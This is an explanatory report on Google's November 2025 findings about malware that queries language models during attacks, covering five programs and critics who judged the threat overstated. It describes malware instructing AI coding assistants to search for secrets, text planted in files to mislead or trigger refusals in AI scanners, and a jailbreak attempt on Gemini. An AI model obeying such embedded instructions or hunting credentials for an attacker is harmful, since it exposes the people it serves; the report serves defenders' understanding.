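# Google's November 2025 report on malware that uses AI while it runs

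## What Google reported and why it saw a new phase

On 5 November 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks state-backed and criminal hackers, reported that attackers had begun to use malware that sends requests to an AI model from the victim's machine while it runs and acts on the answers. Hackers were already using AI chatbots to draft deceptive emails and fix their code. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five pieces of malware with AI features, classifies three as in use in real attacks, and describes the development as "a new operational phase of AI abuse".

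Google says GTIG combines two older teams: the Threat Analysis Group and Mandiant Intelligence, the research side of a security firm that Google bought in 2022. GTIG can examine what suspected hackers type into Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and Google can then shut their accounts. Few outsiders have this access, so they cannot easily repeat much of GTIG's work.

### How malware uses AI, and how defenders recognise malware

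A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text or program code in response to a written request, called a prompt. Gemini is built on one. People mostly use LLMs through a chat window, but programs can also use them through an API, which lets one piece of software send requests to another. The company that runs the model normally requires each request to include an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account.

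Malware that relies on somebody else's LLM has to carry a key, and usually its prompts as well. In *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, a talk on research at the security company SentinelOne, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro treated this as a weakness that defenders can exploit. Each provider's keys have a recognisable format, so analysts can search files for them. They can also search for prompts in the code. The provider can also cancel the key, which stops the malware from getting answers from the LLM.

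Security software recognises malware in two main ways. One relies on static signatures. Analysts pick out a sequence of bytes peculiar to a known malicious file, and the software scans every new file for that sequence. This method is fast and rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses malware that nobody has analysed yet. Attackers can also defeat it by obfuscation, rewriting code so that it looks different but does the same thing, and they did this long before LLMs. *Defenses Against Malware*, a set of Rutgers University course notes, describes how some malware carries its own mutation engine, which adds instructions that do nothing or swaps one instruction for an equivalent each time the program spreads. "Metamorphic" malware rebuilds its whole structure.

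The other method, behavioural detection, examines what a program does when it runs, either in a sealed test environment or on the machine itself. Whatever its code looks like, ransomware still has to go through a victim's files and encrypt them so that the attacker can demand payment. An LLM that keeps rewriting a program is therefore mainly a threat to signature-based detection.

GTIG's claim of a new phase concerns "just-in-time" AI, in which malware leaves out some of its code or commands and obtains them from an LLM during the attack. Sophos, another security company, also has a separate class for malware that calls a commercial LLM's API at runtime to generate its commands. AI-assisted malware, by contrast, is written with an LLM's help before the attack begins, and the finished file need never contact one. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives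 the ransomware FunkSec as an example in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). FunkSec's developers compiled seven variants in six days in January 2025, which Unit 42 took as a sign of LLM help.

### The baseline of January 2025

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) presented its November findings as an update to its earlier report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025). For that report, analysts reviewed the prompts that government-backed hackers and propaganda operations had typed into the Gemini web application. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place over the course of 2024.

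The analysts found hacking groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini. Iranian groups used it most. One of them, APT42, accounted for over 30 per cent of the Iranian groups' use, and much of what it did was preparation for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files). Chinese groups' requests resembled those of an IT administrator trying to streamline daily tasks. Russian groups used Gemini little, and mostly for coding jobs such as converting publicly available malware into another programming language.

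AI saved the attackers time on research, troubleshooting code, translation and writing, but GTIG saw no sign of "novel capabilities". It wrote that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". It compared AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made attack toolkits that both security testers and criminals use, because AI gave skilled hackers a helpful framework and let less skilled ones learn and build faster. Attempts to get round Gemini's safeguards were crude. One group pasted in a publicly available jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model drop its restrictions, and asked for code to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Gemini refused, and the group gave up.

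Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) also distinguished two ways attackers can use LLMs. Attackers can speed up their own work, for instance by having a model write code or phishing emails, or they can instruct a model or AI agent to take a malicious action itself, such as finding sensitive data and sending it out. The overwhelming majority of the use GTIG saw in 2024 was of the first kind. Malware that gets its commands from an LLM during an attack is close to the second.

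The January study measured what people typed into Gemini. In November, GTIG drew on what it called the broader threat landscape, and the main program it cited as evidence does not use Gemini. Some of the difference between the two reports may therefore come from where the analysts looked, but probably not all of it, since GTIG also said it had not identified malware of this kind by any route before 2025.

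### What GTIG held had changed

GTIG's first key finding in November was that it had identified, for the first time, malware families that use LLMs during execution, such as PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. GTIG said these tools generate malicious scripts as they run, obfuscate their own code, and get new functions from a model on demand instead of having them built in. Its full list had five programs.

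| Program | Type | GTIG's grade |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Reverse shell (gives an attacker remote control of a machine) | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Data miner (collects documents and system details) | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Credential stealer (takes login tokens) | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Dropper (installs or launches other software) | Experimental |
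| PROMPTLOCK | Ransomware | Experimental |

"Observed in operations" means GTIG has seen the program used in real attacks. The grade doesn't indicate how many victims there were or how much the AI part helped, and GTIG gave no victim count for any of the five programs. "Experimental" covers programs that appear to be in development or testing, and proofs of concept, which are code written to show that a technique can work.

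The list covers more than just-in-time AI. GTIG described FRUITSHELL as containing text meant to mislead AI-based security tools, which is different from consulting an LLM. The evidence is also uneven, because GTIG discussed PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL at some length but gave the other three only a row each in its table. Most of the document concerns state-backed groups' ordinary misuse of Gemini and an underground market for illicit AI tools. GTIG repeatedly likened the Gemini misuse to its January findings of productivity gains without novel capabilities.

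### The case for a new phase

The most important case is PROMPTSTEAL, a program that asks an LLM for commands and then runs them. The LLM is hosted on Hugging Face, a platform for openly available models. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) identified APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. GTIG called this its "first observation of malware querying an LLM deployed in live operations". The Ukrainian government's computer emergency team calls the program LAMEHUG, and GTIG's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) renames APT28 LAKE RELIC.

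APT28's involvement matters as much as the technique, because a researcher's demonstration can show that malware is able to call an LLM but not that a serious attacker would want it to. APT28 is an established, state-backed group with plenty of conventional tools, and it had at least thought the method worth trying on real targets in wartime. Russian groups had barely figured in the 2024 Gemini data, so there was little in the January baseline to suggest that the first live case would come from one of them.

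Google's second reason for seeing a new phase was where it thought attackers were heading. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), GTIG found PROMPTFLUX while searching VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files that users upload, for code that contacts Gemini. The program's author was uploading new versions, probably to test whether security products caught them. GTIG said that PROMPTFLUX in its current state could not compromise a victim's device or network, but it called the technique "an early and significant indicator" of how attackers will add AI to their campaigns and expected such activity to increase.

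That argument can hold even if the experiments fail, but only if the people behind them intend to attack someone and will keep trying. GTIG had less evidence of this. It could not tie PROMPTFLUX to any known group, and it inferred a financial motive from file names that looked like bait for ordinary computer users. PROMPTLOCK supports the argument less, since GTIG itself recorded it as a proof of concept.

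GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, gave the shortest version of the argument in *AI Autopsy*, a feature for the magazine Assured Intelligence (O'Flaherty, 2025). He conceded that most of the activity was experimental, but told O'Flaherty that "it's a step forward from hypothetical" and added, "It won't be long before this is simply practical."

Early notice also helps defenders. Sandra Joyce, the vice-president in charge of Google Threat Intelligence, made this case in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a Google newsletter for heads of corporate security, on the day the report came out. She argued that security leaders who understand how attackers are innovating can update their defences ahead of the threat (Joyce, 2025). GTIG found PROMPTFLUX, for example, before it could do harm, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then used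 the findings to strengthen Gemini and the classifiers that screen requests to it, so that the model would refuse similar requests in future.

PROMPTSTEAL is a harder case for this part of the argument because it uses Qwen, an open model that Google does not control. Making Gemini refuse more requests does not stop PROMPTSTEAL, which never contacts Gemini. Billy Leonard, GTIG's tech lead, raised the problem with Axios, saying that Google can add safeguards to Gemini but attackers who download an open model may be able to turn its safeguards down. Joyce blurred this difference by listing the disabled assets and the strengthened model under the heading that deals with PROMPTSTEAL. The full report lists those measures under PROMPTFLUX and gives none for PROMPTSTEAL. Defenders elsewhere did learn from the publicity about PROMPTSTEAL what to look for, such as unexpected traffic from an office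 computer to an AI platform.

### "Deploying" or "experimenting"

Google published three texts on 5 November, and their wording differs on the main point. The strong claim is in the first sentence of the report's executive summary, where Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers had gone beyond using AI to work faster and "are deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". In the next sentence, the group announced a new operational phase "involving tools that dynamically alter behavior mid-execution". A reader who stops there will think that several attackers now run self-changing malware against their victims.

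Later in the report, GTIG was more cautious. In its key finding on just-in-time AI, it called the technique "still nascent". When introducing the five programs, it acknowledged that some of the new techniques are experimental and said it was "only now starting to see this type of activity".

Joyce used almost the same sentence as the executive summary, but changed it to say that attackers are "experimenting with deploying" such malware in active operations. Her next sentence makes this unclear again by describing a shift "from experimentation to wider takeup of tools". The announcement on the company's general blog (Google, 2025) uses the mildest wording in its opening lines, where adversaries are "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations". In its list of findings, however, bad actors are already "using" AI-powered malware that can generate scripts and change its own code to avoid detection.

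These versions can be checked against GTIG's own grades. "Deploying" is fair for three programs, but PROMPTSTEAL is the only live case of malware querying an LLM that GTIG documented in any detail. QUIETVAULT, which uses AI tools already on the victim's machine, may count as another, though a single table row is weak evidence. Only PROMPTFLUX changes its own code, and GTIG graded it experimental. So no program on the list both rewrites itself with an LLM and has been seen in an attack. The company blog item combines the two, and the opening of the executive summary is easily read the same way. GTIG's narrower statement, about its first observation of malware querying an LLM in live operations, fits its evidence much better.

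In interviews, GTIG's staff stayed closer to the report's cautious passages. Hultquist said "most of this is experimental", which is milder even than the table, where three of the five programs are graded operational. He was presumably describing the maturity of the AI techniques rather than counting programs. Leonard told Axios "This isn't 'the sky is falling, end of the world'", and added that attackers were adopting the same technologies as defenders.

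## What each of the five programs does with AI

### PROMPTSTEAL

CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, made PROMPTSTEAL public on 17 July 2025 under the name LAMEHUG, in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). UAC-0001 is CERT-UA's label for APT28. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of malware and attack techniques, also lists the two names as one program in *LAMEHUG* (2026).

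The attack began with emails to Ukrainian executive bodies that seemed to come from an official at the relevant ministry. CERT-UA learned of them on 10 July. The attackers sent the emails from a compromised account and attached a ZIP archive named to look like a PDF. According to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), an English-language account from the agency that runs CERT-UA, the archive held a Python program that the attackers controlled through legitimate servers they had also compromised. Zahorulko's *UAC-0001 (APT28) Attack Detection*, written for the security company SOC Prime, reports that investigators then found at least two more variants, which sent out the stolen data in different ways.

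Simonovich (2025), in *Analyzing LAMEHUG*, analyzed the samples for the network security company Cato Networks. One variant opens a decoy document. Others pose as AI image generators and do contact an image model, which gives the user something to look at while the program steals data in the background. PROMPTSTEAL sends two requests through Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model for writing code from the Chinese company Alibaba. The first is for Windows commands that gather details of the computer and its network. The second is for commands that copy office documents, PDFs and text files from the user's main folders into a single folder. PROMPTSTEAL runs whatever the model returns without checking it, then sends the results to the attackers.

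Both requests are fixed text inside the program, encoded so that a casual reader won't spot them. The program sends Qwen no information about the machine it is running on, and Qwen's answers don't affect what the program asks for next. APT28's programmers had already decided what to steal, so the model only writes the commands. CERT-UA recorded one of its answers, a long chain of standard Windows administration commands that any competent programmer could have written into the program.

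Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at MITRE, described an advantage of leaving the usual malicious code out of the file. Someone scanning it would instead find tasks described in ordinary language, he said in *MITRE*, an Infosecurity Magazine article from the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. He still called the operation "fairly primitive" and saw no "intelligent control", because the human operators had scripted everything above the lowest level. His own team had built a nearly identical prototype in its lab.

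The method also makes the program dependent on Hugging Face. Simonovich counted about 270 Hugging Face access tokens, which work like API keys, and GTIG thinks the attackers probably stole the ones they used. Presumably they wanted so many in case Hugging Face cancelled some.

CERT-UA attributed the attack to APT28 with moderate confidence. It gave no reasons, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025). GTIG named APT28 without that qualification and dated its own finding to June, before the emails that CERT-UA investigated. It didn't publish its evidence for the attribution either, so outsiders can't check how the two organisations, which had different sources, reached the same conclusion.

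The evidence that attackers used PROMPTSTEAL on real targets is much firmer. Simonovich still judged it a proof of concept because its code was simple, it had several variants, and its developers had not tried to disguise its traffic to an AI service. He thought APT28 was using Ukraine as a testing ground. That is compatible with the grade Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) gave the malware, since testing it on real officials is still an attack. GTIG also found newer samples with added obfuscation and a different way of communicating with the attackers' server, so development continued. Neither GTIG nor SSSCIP reported how many people had opened the attachment or what the attackers had obtained.

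### QUIETVAULT

QUIETVAULT steals login tokens for GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and for npm, a registry from which they install JavaScript packages. GTIG's table did not list where anyone had used it, but Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) identifies it as the code that an unknown group inserted into Nx, a popular tool for building software, in August 2025. Researchers call that attack "s1ngularity", after the name the malware gave to the repositories where it posted stolen data.

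Google Cloud dates the break-in at Nx to 24 August. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports in *s1ngularity* (2025) that the malicious versions appeared on npm on 26 August. When a developer installed or updated Nx, a script ran automatically and collected tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys used to log in to remote machines. It then posted them to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

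Many developers have an AI coding assistant installed that they can run by typing commands, and QUIETVAULT ran Claude, Gemini and Q this way. It told the assistant to search the disk for configuration files and other places where secrets are often stored, and to write a list of their locations. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it launched the assistants with options whose names mark them as dangerous. The attackers did not need an API key or a model of their own, so defenders could not stop the malware by cancelling a key inside it. These assistants can also plan their own searches, so QUIETVAULT leaves more to the AI than PROMPTSTEAL leaves to Qwen, though here too the attackers wrote the instruction in advance.

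Google's accounts differ on how much the AI contributed. In GTIG's table, QUIETVAULT steals GitHub and npm tokens and uses the assistant to look for other secrets. Mandiant, describing a case it investigated, wrote that the assistant helped find and steal those same tokens. Google Cloud wrote more cautiously that the malware used the assistant in an "attempt" to list files. If GTIG is right, ordinary code stole the tokens, the most damaging items taken, and would have done so without AI.

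According to The Hacker News, GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found as many as 1,346 repositories named after the attack, and the leak contained 2,349 distinct secrets. Those figures cover the whole theft and don't separate out what the AI assistants found.

Google Cloud also described an attack on one company that began when an employee opened a code editor with an Nx add-on, which updated itself and ran QUIETVAULT. A group that Google tracks as UNC6426 used the employee's stolen GitHub token to get into the company's systems, and gained full administrator rights over its Amazon cloud account in less than 72 hours. The group copied files, destroyed production systems and made the company's private code public. It relied on an existing tool for extracting secrets and on an automated account with far too many permissions. Google Cloud described no use of AI after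 the first theft.

QUIETVAULT has the clearest record of damage among the five programs, and GTIG's classification of it as operational is well supported. It is weaker evidence that AI made the damage possible. Mandiant declined to call 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

### FRUITSHELL

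FRUITSHELL is a reverse shell written in PowerShell, a scripting language for Windows administration. It doesn't use an AI model, but GTIG lists it because it contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools. An LLM analyzing a file also processes text that has no effect on how the program runs, so an attacker can use such text to try to influence the LLM's verdict.

GTIG listed FRUITSHELL as observed in operations but named no attacker, target or date, and did not report whether the text aimed at AI had ever fooled a security tool. Because the program is publicly available, an attacker could have chosen it for its remote control and ignored that text. Its use in operations is therefore weak evidence that attackers wanted this feature.

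ESET, a Slovak security company, found a trick similar to FRUITSHELL's in a script that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, used against a target in Ukraine. The group had added a comment designed to trigger an AI scanner's safety rules so that the scanner would refuse to examine the rest of the file. The intention is much clearer than in FRUITSHELL's case because UAC-0099 wrote the comment for its own attack.

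### PROMPTFLUX

PROMPTFLUX is a Windows script that runs a decoy installer while a module named "Thinking Robot" contacts Gemini. The module periodically requests code for evading antivirus software, and its prompt specifies that Gemini return only code so that the script can process the answer automatically. The script contains its author's API key. It sends requests to the latest stable release of one line of Gemini models, so it should keep working when Google retires an older release.

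In its table, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) called regeneration PROMPTFLUX's "primary capability", in which Gemini rewrites the program's source code and PROMPTFLUX saves the new version in a folder from which Windows starts programs automatically. But in the text, GTIG reported that the malware's author had commented out the self-update function, marking those lines so that the computer skips them. The version GTIG examined could ask for new code and log Gemini's answers, but the part that would have replaced the old script was switched off.

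The two descriptions are consistent if the table covers the design of the whole family and the text covers one sample. GTIG did find several variants, including one that replaced Thinking Robot with a function meant to have Gemini rewrite the entire script every hour. Each new copy was supposed to keep the decoy, the API key and the rewriting instructions so that it could produce the next one. GTIG described this variant's instructions to Gemini but did not report that any rewritten copy had run successfully.

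GTIG classed the program as experimental because some of its features were disabled, its author had capped its requests to Gemini, and it could not compromise a victim. GTIG also reported that the program tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, but the decoy is the only thing it described those copies installing.

*PromptFlux*, by the security software company Splunk, also classes the program as a proof of concept. It describes Gemini as a channel for receiving instructions or sending data out, whereas GTIG described only requests for new or rewritten code. GTIG's account is better supported because it names the functions involved and explains what they do.

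### PROMPTLOCK

Academic researchers at New York University created PROMPTLOCK. On 27 August 2025, ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered a new kind of ransomware that used an AI model to write its attack scripts as it ran. ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal and knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded them. Md Raz, a doctoral student on the team, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'* that he and his colleagues had uploaded the prototype during final testing. They had not clearly marked it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

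iTnews reported that ESET had taken the files for functional ransomware made by criminals, and NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* likewise has ESET mistaking the prototype for an active threat. That overstates the error. ESET called PromptLock a proof of concept in its first announcement, although it added that the threat was "very real" and presented the discovery as a possible turning point for cybercrime. What it got wrong was who had made the program and why. One clue was a Bitcoin address in the instructions for the ransom note, which reportedly belonged to Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor and would have been useless to a criminal who wanted to be paid.

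On 3 September, ESET (2025) added a correction to its blog post, acknowledging that the samples closely resembled the university's prototype. It maintained that they were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. Two months later, GTIG described PROMPTLOCK as a proof of concept in a section on threat actors developing new AI capabilities, but did not mention New York University.

The experiment was more ambitious than any program on GTIG's list that attackers are known to have used. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested whether an LLM could conduct a ransomware attack from start to finish without human direction. Their program contains written instructions and a small script interpreter, and the model writes the attack code during the attack. The program surveys the machine, picks out files that look sensitive, attacks them and then writes a ransom note. When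 a script fails, the model receives feedback on the error and tries again.

The model also chooses whether to copy the files to the attacker, encrypt them or destroy them, based on what the earlier steps revealed about the machine. PROMPTSTEAL has no equivalent step.

The team tested the program on a Windows computer, a company server and a small computer standing in for an industrial controller. They prepared ten sets of files for each machine, hiding ten sensitive files among a few hundred ordinary ones. They used two open models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

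| Result | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files identified, all machines | 63% | 69% |
| Sensitive files identified, industrial controller | 38% | 48% |
| Success at extracting file contents, by machine | 90–100% | 10–40% |
| Encryption code correct, where encryption ran | 1 case in 8 | Every case |

Both models almost always chose the expected attack, which was copying on the personal computer, encryption on the server and destruction on the controller. The only exception was when the smaller model chose both copying and encryption for a server. Its encryption code usually contained small errors. The team thought an attacker could normally adjust the decryption tool to account for them, but that in rare cases the victim's files might be unrecoverable even after payment.

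The larger model wrote better code but often refused to extract the contents of private files. In one closely monitored run, the program skipped the failed step and still encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files. The ransom note was less personal because the program had no file contents to put in it.

The generated code differed every time, even when the instructions were identical, which makes signature-based detection harder. A complete attack used about 23,000 tokens (the small units of text by which AI companies charge) and would have cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices. An attacker running an open model would not pay this fee.

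Raz and colleagues said they assumed that the attacker had already got into the machine and could reach an AI model. They also said their prototype did not gain higher privileges, spread to other computers or use advanced methods of avoiding security software, and had no way to stay on the machine long term. The team did not stress that many of the planted files had names that gave them away, including one labelled as an export of passwords, which also made the test easier than a real attack. The results show that a model can connect the stages of an attack and make simple choices between them, on machines where the researchers had removed several of the hardest problems.

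### What "observed in operations" covers

GTIG saw three of the five programs in real attacks, and of those only PROMPTSTEAL gets the commands it runs from a remote model. QUIETVAULT comes closest, because it uses coding assistants such as Claude and Gemini, which normally rely on models running on their makers' servers, but it uses them to get a list of files. GTIG's evidence that attackers had begun using malware that gets its commands from a remote model is therefore limited to one program used by a single hacking group.

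## The objection that the threat was overstated

### The press in November 2025

PROMPTSTEAL was Google's best evidence, but several headlines in November 2025 were about self-rewriting malware, which on GTIG's list means PROMPTFLUX. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) reported that PROMPTFLUX rewrites its code every hour and "continually mutates", but not that it was unable to compromise a device or that GTIG had found its self-update function switched off in one version. The article did mention that many of the examples "remain experimental", but only in half a sentence further down, and without saying which ones.

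Axios led with the news that AI-powered malware "is here". APT28's use of PROMPTSTEAL makes that headline defensible, but the article described the programs less carefully. Axios wrote that both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL could use AI to obfuscate their own code, repeating a line from GTIG's key findings that is true only of PROMPTFLUX. It also wrote that hackers could interact with PROMPTSTEAL through prompts, much as they would with a chatbot, but the program's two requests are fixed in advance. The caveat that both programs were "pretty nascent" came after these claims.

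ITPro's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware* makes the opposite mistake, with a headline more reassuring than anything GTIG wrote. The article took GTIG's finding that PROMPTFLUX could not compromise a device and applied it to the new techniques in general, a few paragraphs after reporting that attackers had used PROMPTSTEAL. It then quoted two alarmed people from security companies. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam compared the discovery to a science fiction film come to life. Nick Tausek of Swimlane said there was "nothing for security teams to look to as guidance", although CERT-UA had published its account of PROMPTSTEAL more than three months earlier.

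Other outlets made clear that some of the malware was experimental. The Register's *Attackers abuse Gemini AI to develop ‘Thinking Robot’ malware* (2025) said that PROMPTFLUX was not yet "attack-ready" and that PROMPTLOCK had come from a university. Even PC Gamer's *Great, now even malware is using LLMs to rewrite its code* called PROMPTFLUX only experimental. But HotHardware's *Google Flags AI Malware Surge As Hackers Use LLMs To Mutate Code* called five programs a "surge", although GTIG had given no count of attacks that could support the word.

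The worst distortion came from Aviatrix, which sells network security products. It wrote that PROMPTFLUX had got into corporate computers through email attachments and then spread inside companies. GTIG reported neither, and judged that nobody was using the program in attacks. Aviatrix contradicted itself further down the same page, where it recorded "no confirmed compromises". It also recommended its own products as the remedy.

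### Whether PROMPTFLUX could have worked

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, criticised the PROMPTFLUX finding on LinkedIn. The Hacker News (2025) quoted him as accusing companies of "overblowing the significance of AI slop malware". He wrote that PROMPTFLUX's author had assumed that Gemini "just instinctively knows how to evade antiviruses (it doesn't)". Nothing in the program ensured that each new version would run or differ from the last, and the rewriting function was switched off anyway. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, made the same point about Gemini to O'Flaherty and concluded that "it doesn't work".

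GTIG had itself reported that the function was switched off and that the program could not compromise anyone, so the two sides barely disagree about the version that existed. They disagree about how useful a finished version would be, and some of Hutchins's points on that question are stronger than others.

LLMs can sometimes help malware evade antivirus software, so it is too strong to say that they don't know how. In a talk at Black Hat Europe, written up as xorlab's *From Vibe Hacking to Agentic Threats*, security researcher Candid Wüest said that researchers had used LLMs to get existing malware past static detection with changes as simple as renaming variables and splitting up pieces of text. These changes rarely defeat behavioural detection. He also said that Outflank had trained a model specifically to generate malware, and that its samples got past Microsoft Defender about 8 per cent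 of the time. PROMPTFLUX only sent requests to a general-purpose model, and GTIG didn't describe any step in which the program checked whether the model's suggestions had worked.

Whether each version would differ depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. Raz and colleagues got different code every time from identical instructions. PROMPTSTEAL's developers set the temperature to 0.1, and according to xorlab the commands returned were identical in 99 per cent of cases, so static signatures still worked. GTIG didn't give PROMPTFLUX's temperature.

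Reliability is probably the bigger problem. In the variant meant to rewrite itself every hour, the author told Gemini to keep the parts that the next copy would need, but the instruction couldn't guarantee that it would. Wüest built an AI-driven prototype and found that roughly 20 per cent of the code its models wrote didn't work. Having a second model check the code helped only marginally. If PROMPTFLUX failed as often, and each copy depended on the one before, it would have about a one in ten chance of still running after ten rewrites. This is only an illustration, because Wüest's prototype did a different and more varied job.

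### Whether the programs are easy to detect

Martin Kraemer, an adviser at the security training company KnowBe4, expected PROMPTLOCK and QUIETVAULT to have "limited to no impact" on defenders for the time being. He told O'Flaherty that more than a third of the leading scanners on VirusTotal detected PROMPTLOCK. She also reports, apparently from him, that more than half detected QUIETVAULT.

O'Flaherty published these figures in late November, about three months after both programs became public. By then security companies had had plenty of time to obtain the files and write signatures for them, so a high count doesn't show how many scanners would have flagged either file on its first day. QUIETVAULT's victims had already lost their tokens in August. The counts may also understate the protection people have, because a scanner on VirusTotal doesn't necessarily run the behavioural checks that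 the same company's product runs on a customer's computer. And "more than a third" could mean that nearly two-thirds of the scanners still missed PROMPTLOCK after all the publicity.

Attackers can also check how many scanners flag a program and keep changing it until fewer do, as PROMPTFLUX's author apparently did. But Steve Miller, who leads GTIG's technical work on AI threats, told The Register that it was "exceedingly rare" for a script of this type to contact an AI service, so PROMPTFLUX's use of one to avoid detection helped expose it.

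Wüest's evidence was better than the scanner counts because he looked at how the programs are built. PROMPTSTEAL's file stays the same even when its commands vary, so an ordinary signature can match it. PROMPTLOCK's prompts are fixed text that defenders can search for. Behavioural detection can still catch the encryption, whether a person or a model wrote the code. Few defenders may have encountered such programs, since Unit 42 found only 12 of 405 AI-linked samples on customers' machines in data running to June 2025.

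### Dependence on an outside model

David Sancho, a senior threat researcher at Trend Micro, thought that calling an outside model made malware weaker. The attack fails if the call fails, and the call can reveal the malware, because on a network where nobody uses Gemini it "would be a distinct signal". He also noted that Google had already disabled the API keys, which made new infections ineffective.

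O'Flaherty also reports Sancho as saying that all the samples call Gemini to modify their source code. This is wrong, though she was paraphrasing him and the mistake may not be his. Google Threat Intelligence Group described only PROMPTFLUX as doing this. PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTLOCK use other companies' models, FRUITSHELL uses none, and QUIETVAULT can use Gemini, but to search the disk rather than to write new source code. The error matters because Google's action against PROMPTFLUX's keys did not stop the three programs that attackers were actually using.

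Sancho's argument does apply to PROMPTSTEAL. xorlab counted 283 Hugging Face keys in it, slightly more than Simonovich did, and reported that none of them is still valid. But the keys were cancelled too late to protect the first targets.

QUIETVAULT is the main exception, because it carries no API key for a provider to cancel, and it is normal for a programmer's computer to contact Claude or Gemini. But the attacker still depends on somebody else's AI, and the companies that make these assistants could train them to refuse this kind of search.

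Open models offer another way round the problem. Wüest pointed out that PROMPTLOCK can send its requests to a server the attacker controls, where no AI company can block them. It could also run the model on the victim's machine, but that would mean downloading about 13 gigabytes, which he expected to set off alarms on a typical laptop. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, said in *AI Malware* that public reporting contained no confirmed case of malware that brings its own model and runs it on the victim's machine.

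### How much was new

Rik Ferguson, vice-president of security intelligence at Forescout, was more impressed. He told O'Flaherty that Google's examples were not the first AI-enabled malware but were the first to show AI at work inside the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that make up an attack. PROMPTSTEAL fits that description. But he overstated the programs' abilities when he added that PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL call a model to "mutate, plan and fetch fresh functions on demand". GTIG didn't describe either program as using a model to plan, and PROMPTSTEAL doesn't rewrite itself.

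CivAI's *Google found real examples of AI-powered malware* gives a more specific reason for concern. Conventional obfuscation can vary a program only so much without a human programmer. PROMPTFLUX doesn't have this limit, so antivirus software might have difficulty adapting to it. CivAI also said that the malware did not seem to be in wide use.

Hutchins answered this kind of argument in an interview for Expel, the security company where he works. *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) reports him saying that criminals can already buy tools that rewrite malware very well, and that attackers have no reason "to implement a worse version of an existing technology just because it uses AI". He said security companies had moved to behavioural detection because of such tools. He wrongly implied that signatures had disappeared, but his point about behavioural detection holds.

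Scholes had also tried writing malware with AI. When he played a novice, it usually didn't work. When he played someone of middling skill, he got malware that relied on common techniques, which security software is most likely to recognise. When he played an expert, he worked a little faster but found no new technique. He describes this as "a lower floor, not a higher ceiling", meaning that more people can carry out attacks but the best attackers gain little. He tested malware written with AI's help, so his results are weaker evidence about programs that consult a model during an attack.

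Some other critics questioned the attackers' competence. In the week of Google's announcement, the Risky Bulletin issue *Europol arrests payment service executives for role in credit card fraud ring* said, "It's just five malware strains, and they're all garbage." A few days later, *Why AI in malware is lame* (Uren and The Grugq, 2025) discussed how criminals and even state hackers were "being dumb about using AI". Even if both criticisms are correct, Google could still be right that attackers had begun trying to use AI in malware. QUIETVAULT also did serious damage, even if its use of AI was crude.

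Recorded Future complained that vendors make stronger claims about "first-ever" AI malware than anyone can verify, but its ratings agree with GTIG's. On a five-level scale of how far attackers have put AI to use, it placed PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK, the two programs that GTIG called experimental, on the lowest level, FRUITSHELL on the second, and PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT on the third.

Wüest raised a better objection to GTIG's forecast that such malware would become more common. Malware of this kind took more than two and a half years after ChatGPT's release to appear in real attacks, which suggested to him that most attackers don't find the idea compelling. He expected them to run AI on their own systems instead and leave only a small, simple program on the victim's machine to carry out commands. If so, malware that contacts a model could stay rare even as attackers use AI much more.

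### Attention and commercial interest

Gee called the discoveries "pretty minor" and worried that they would distract companies from basic security. He told O'Flaherty that attackers still put huge companies out of action for months by phoning a service desk and asking for a password reset. He wanted companies to work on things like multi-factor authentication, rapid incident response and control of stolen login tokens before worrying about AI malware.

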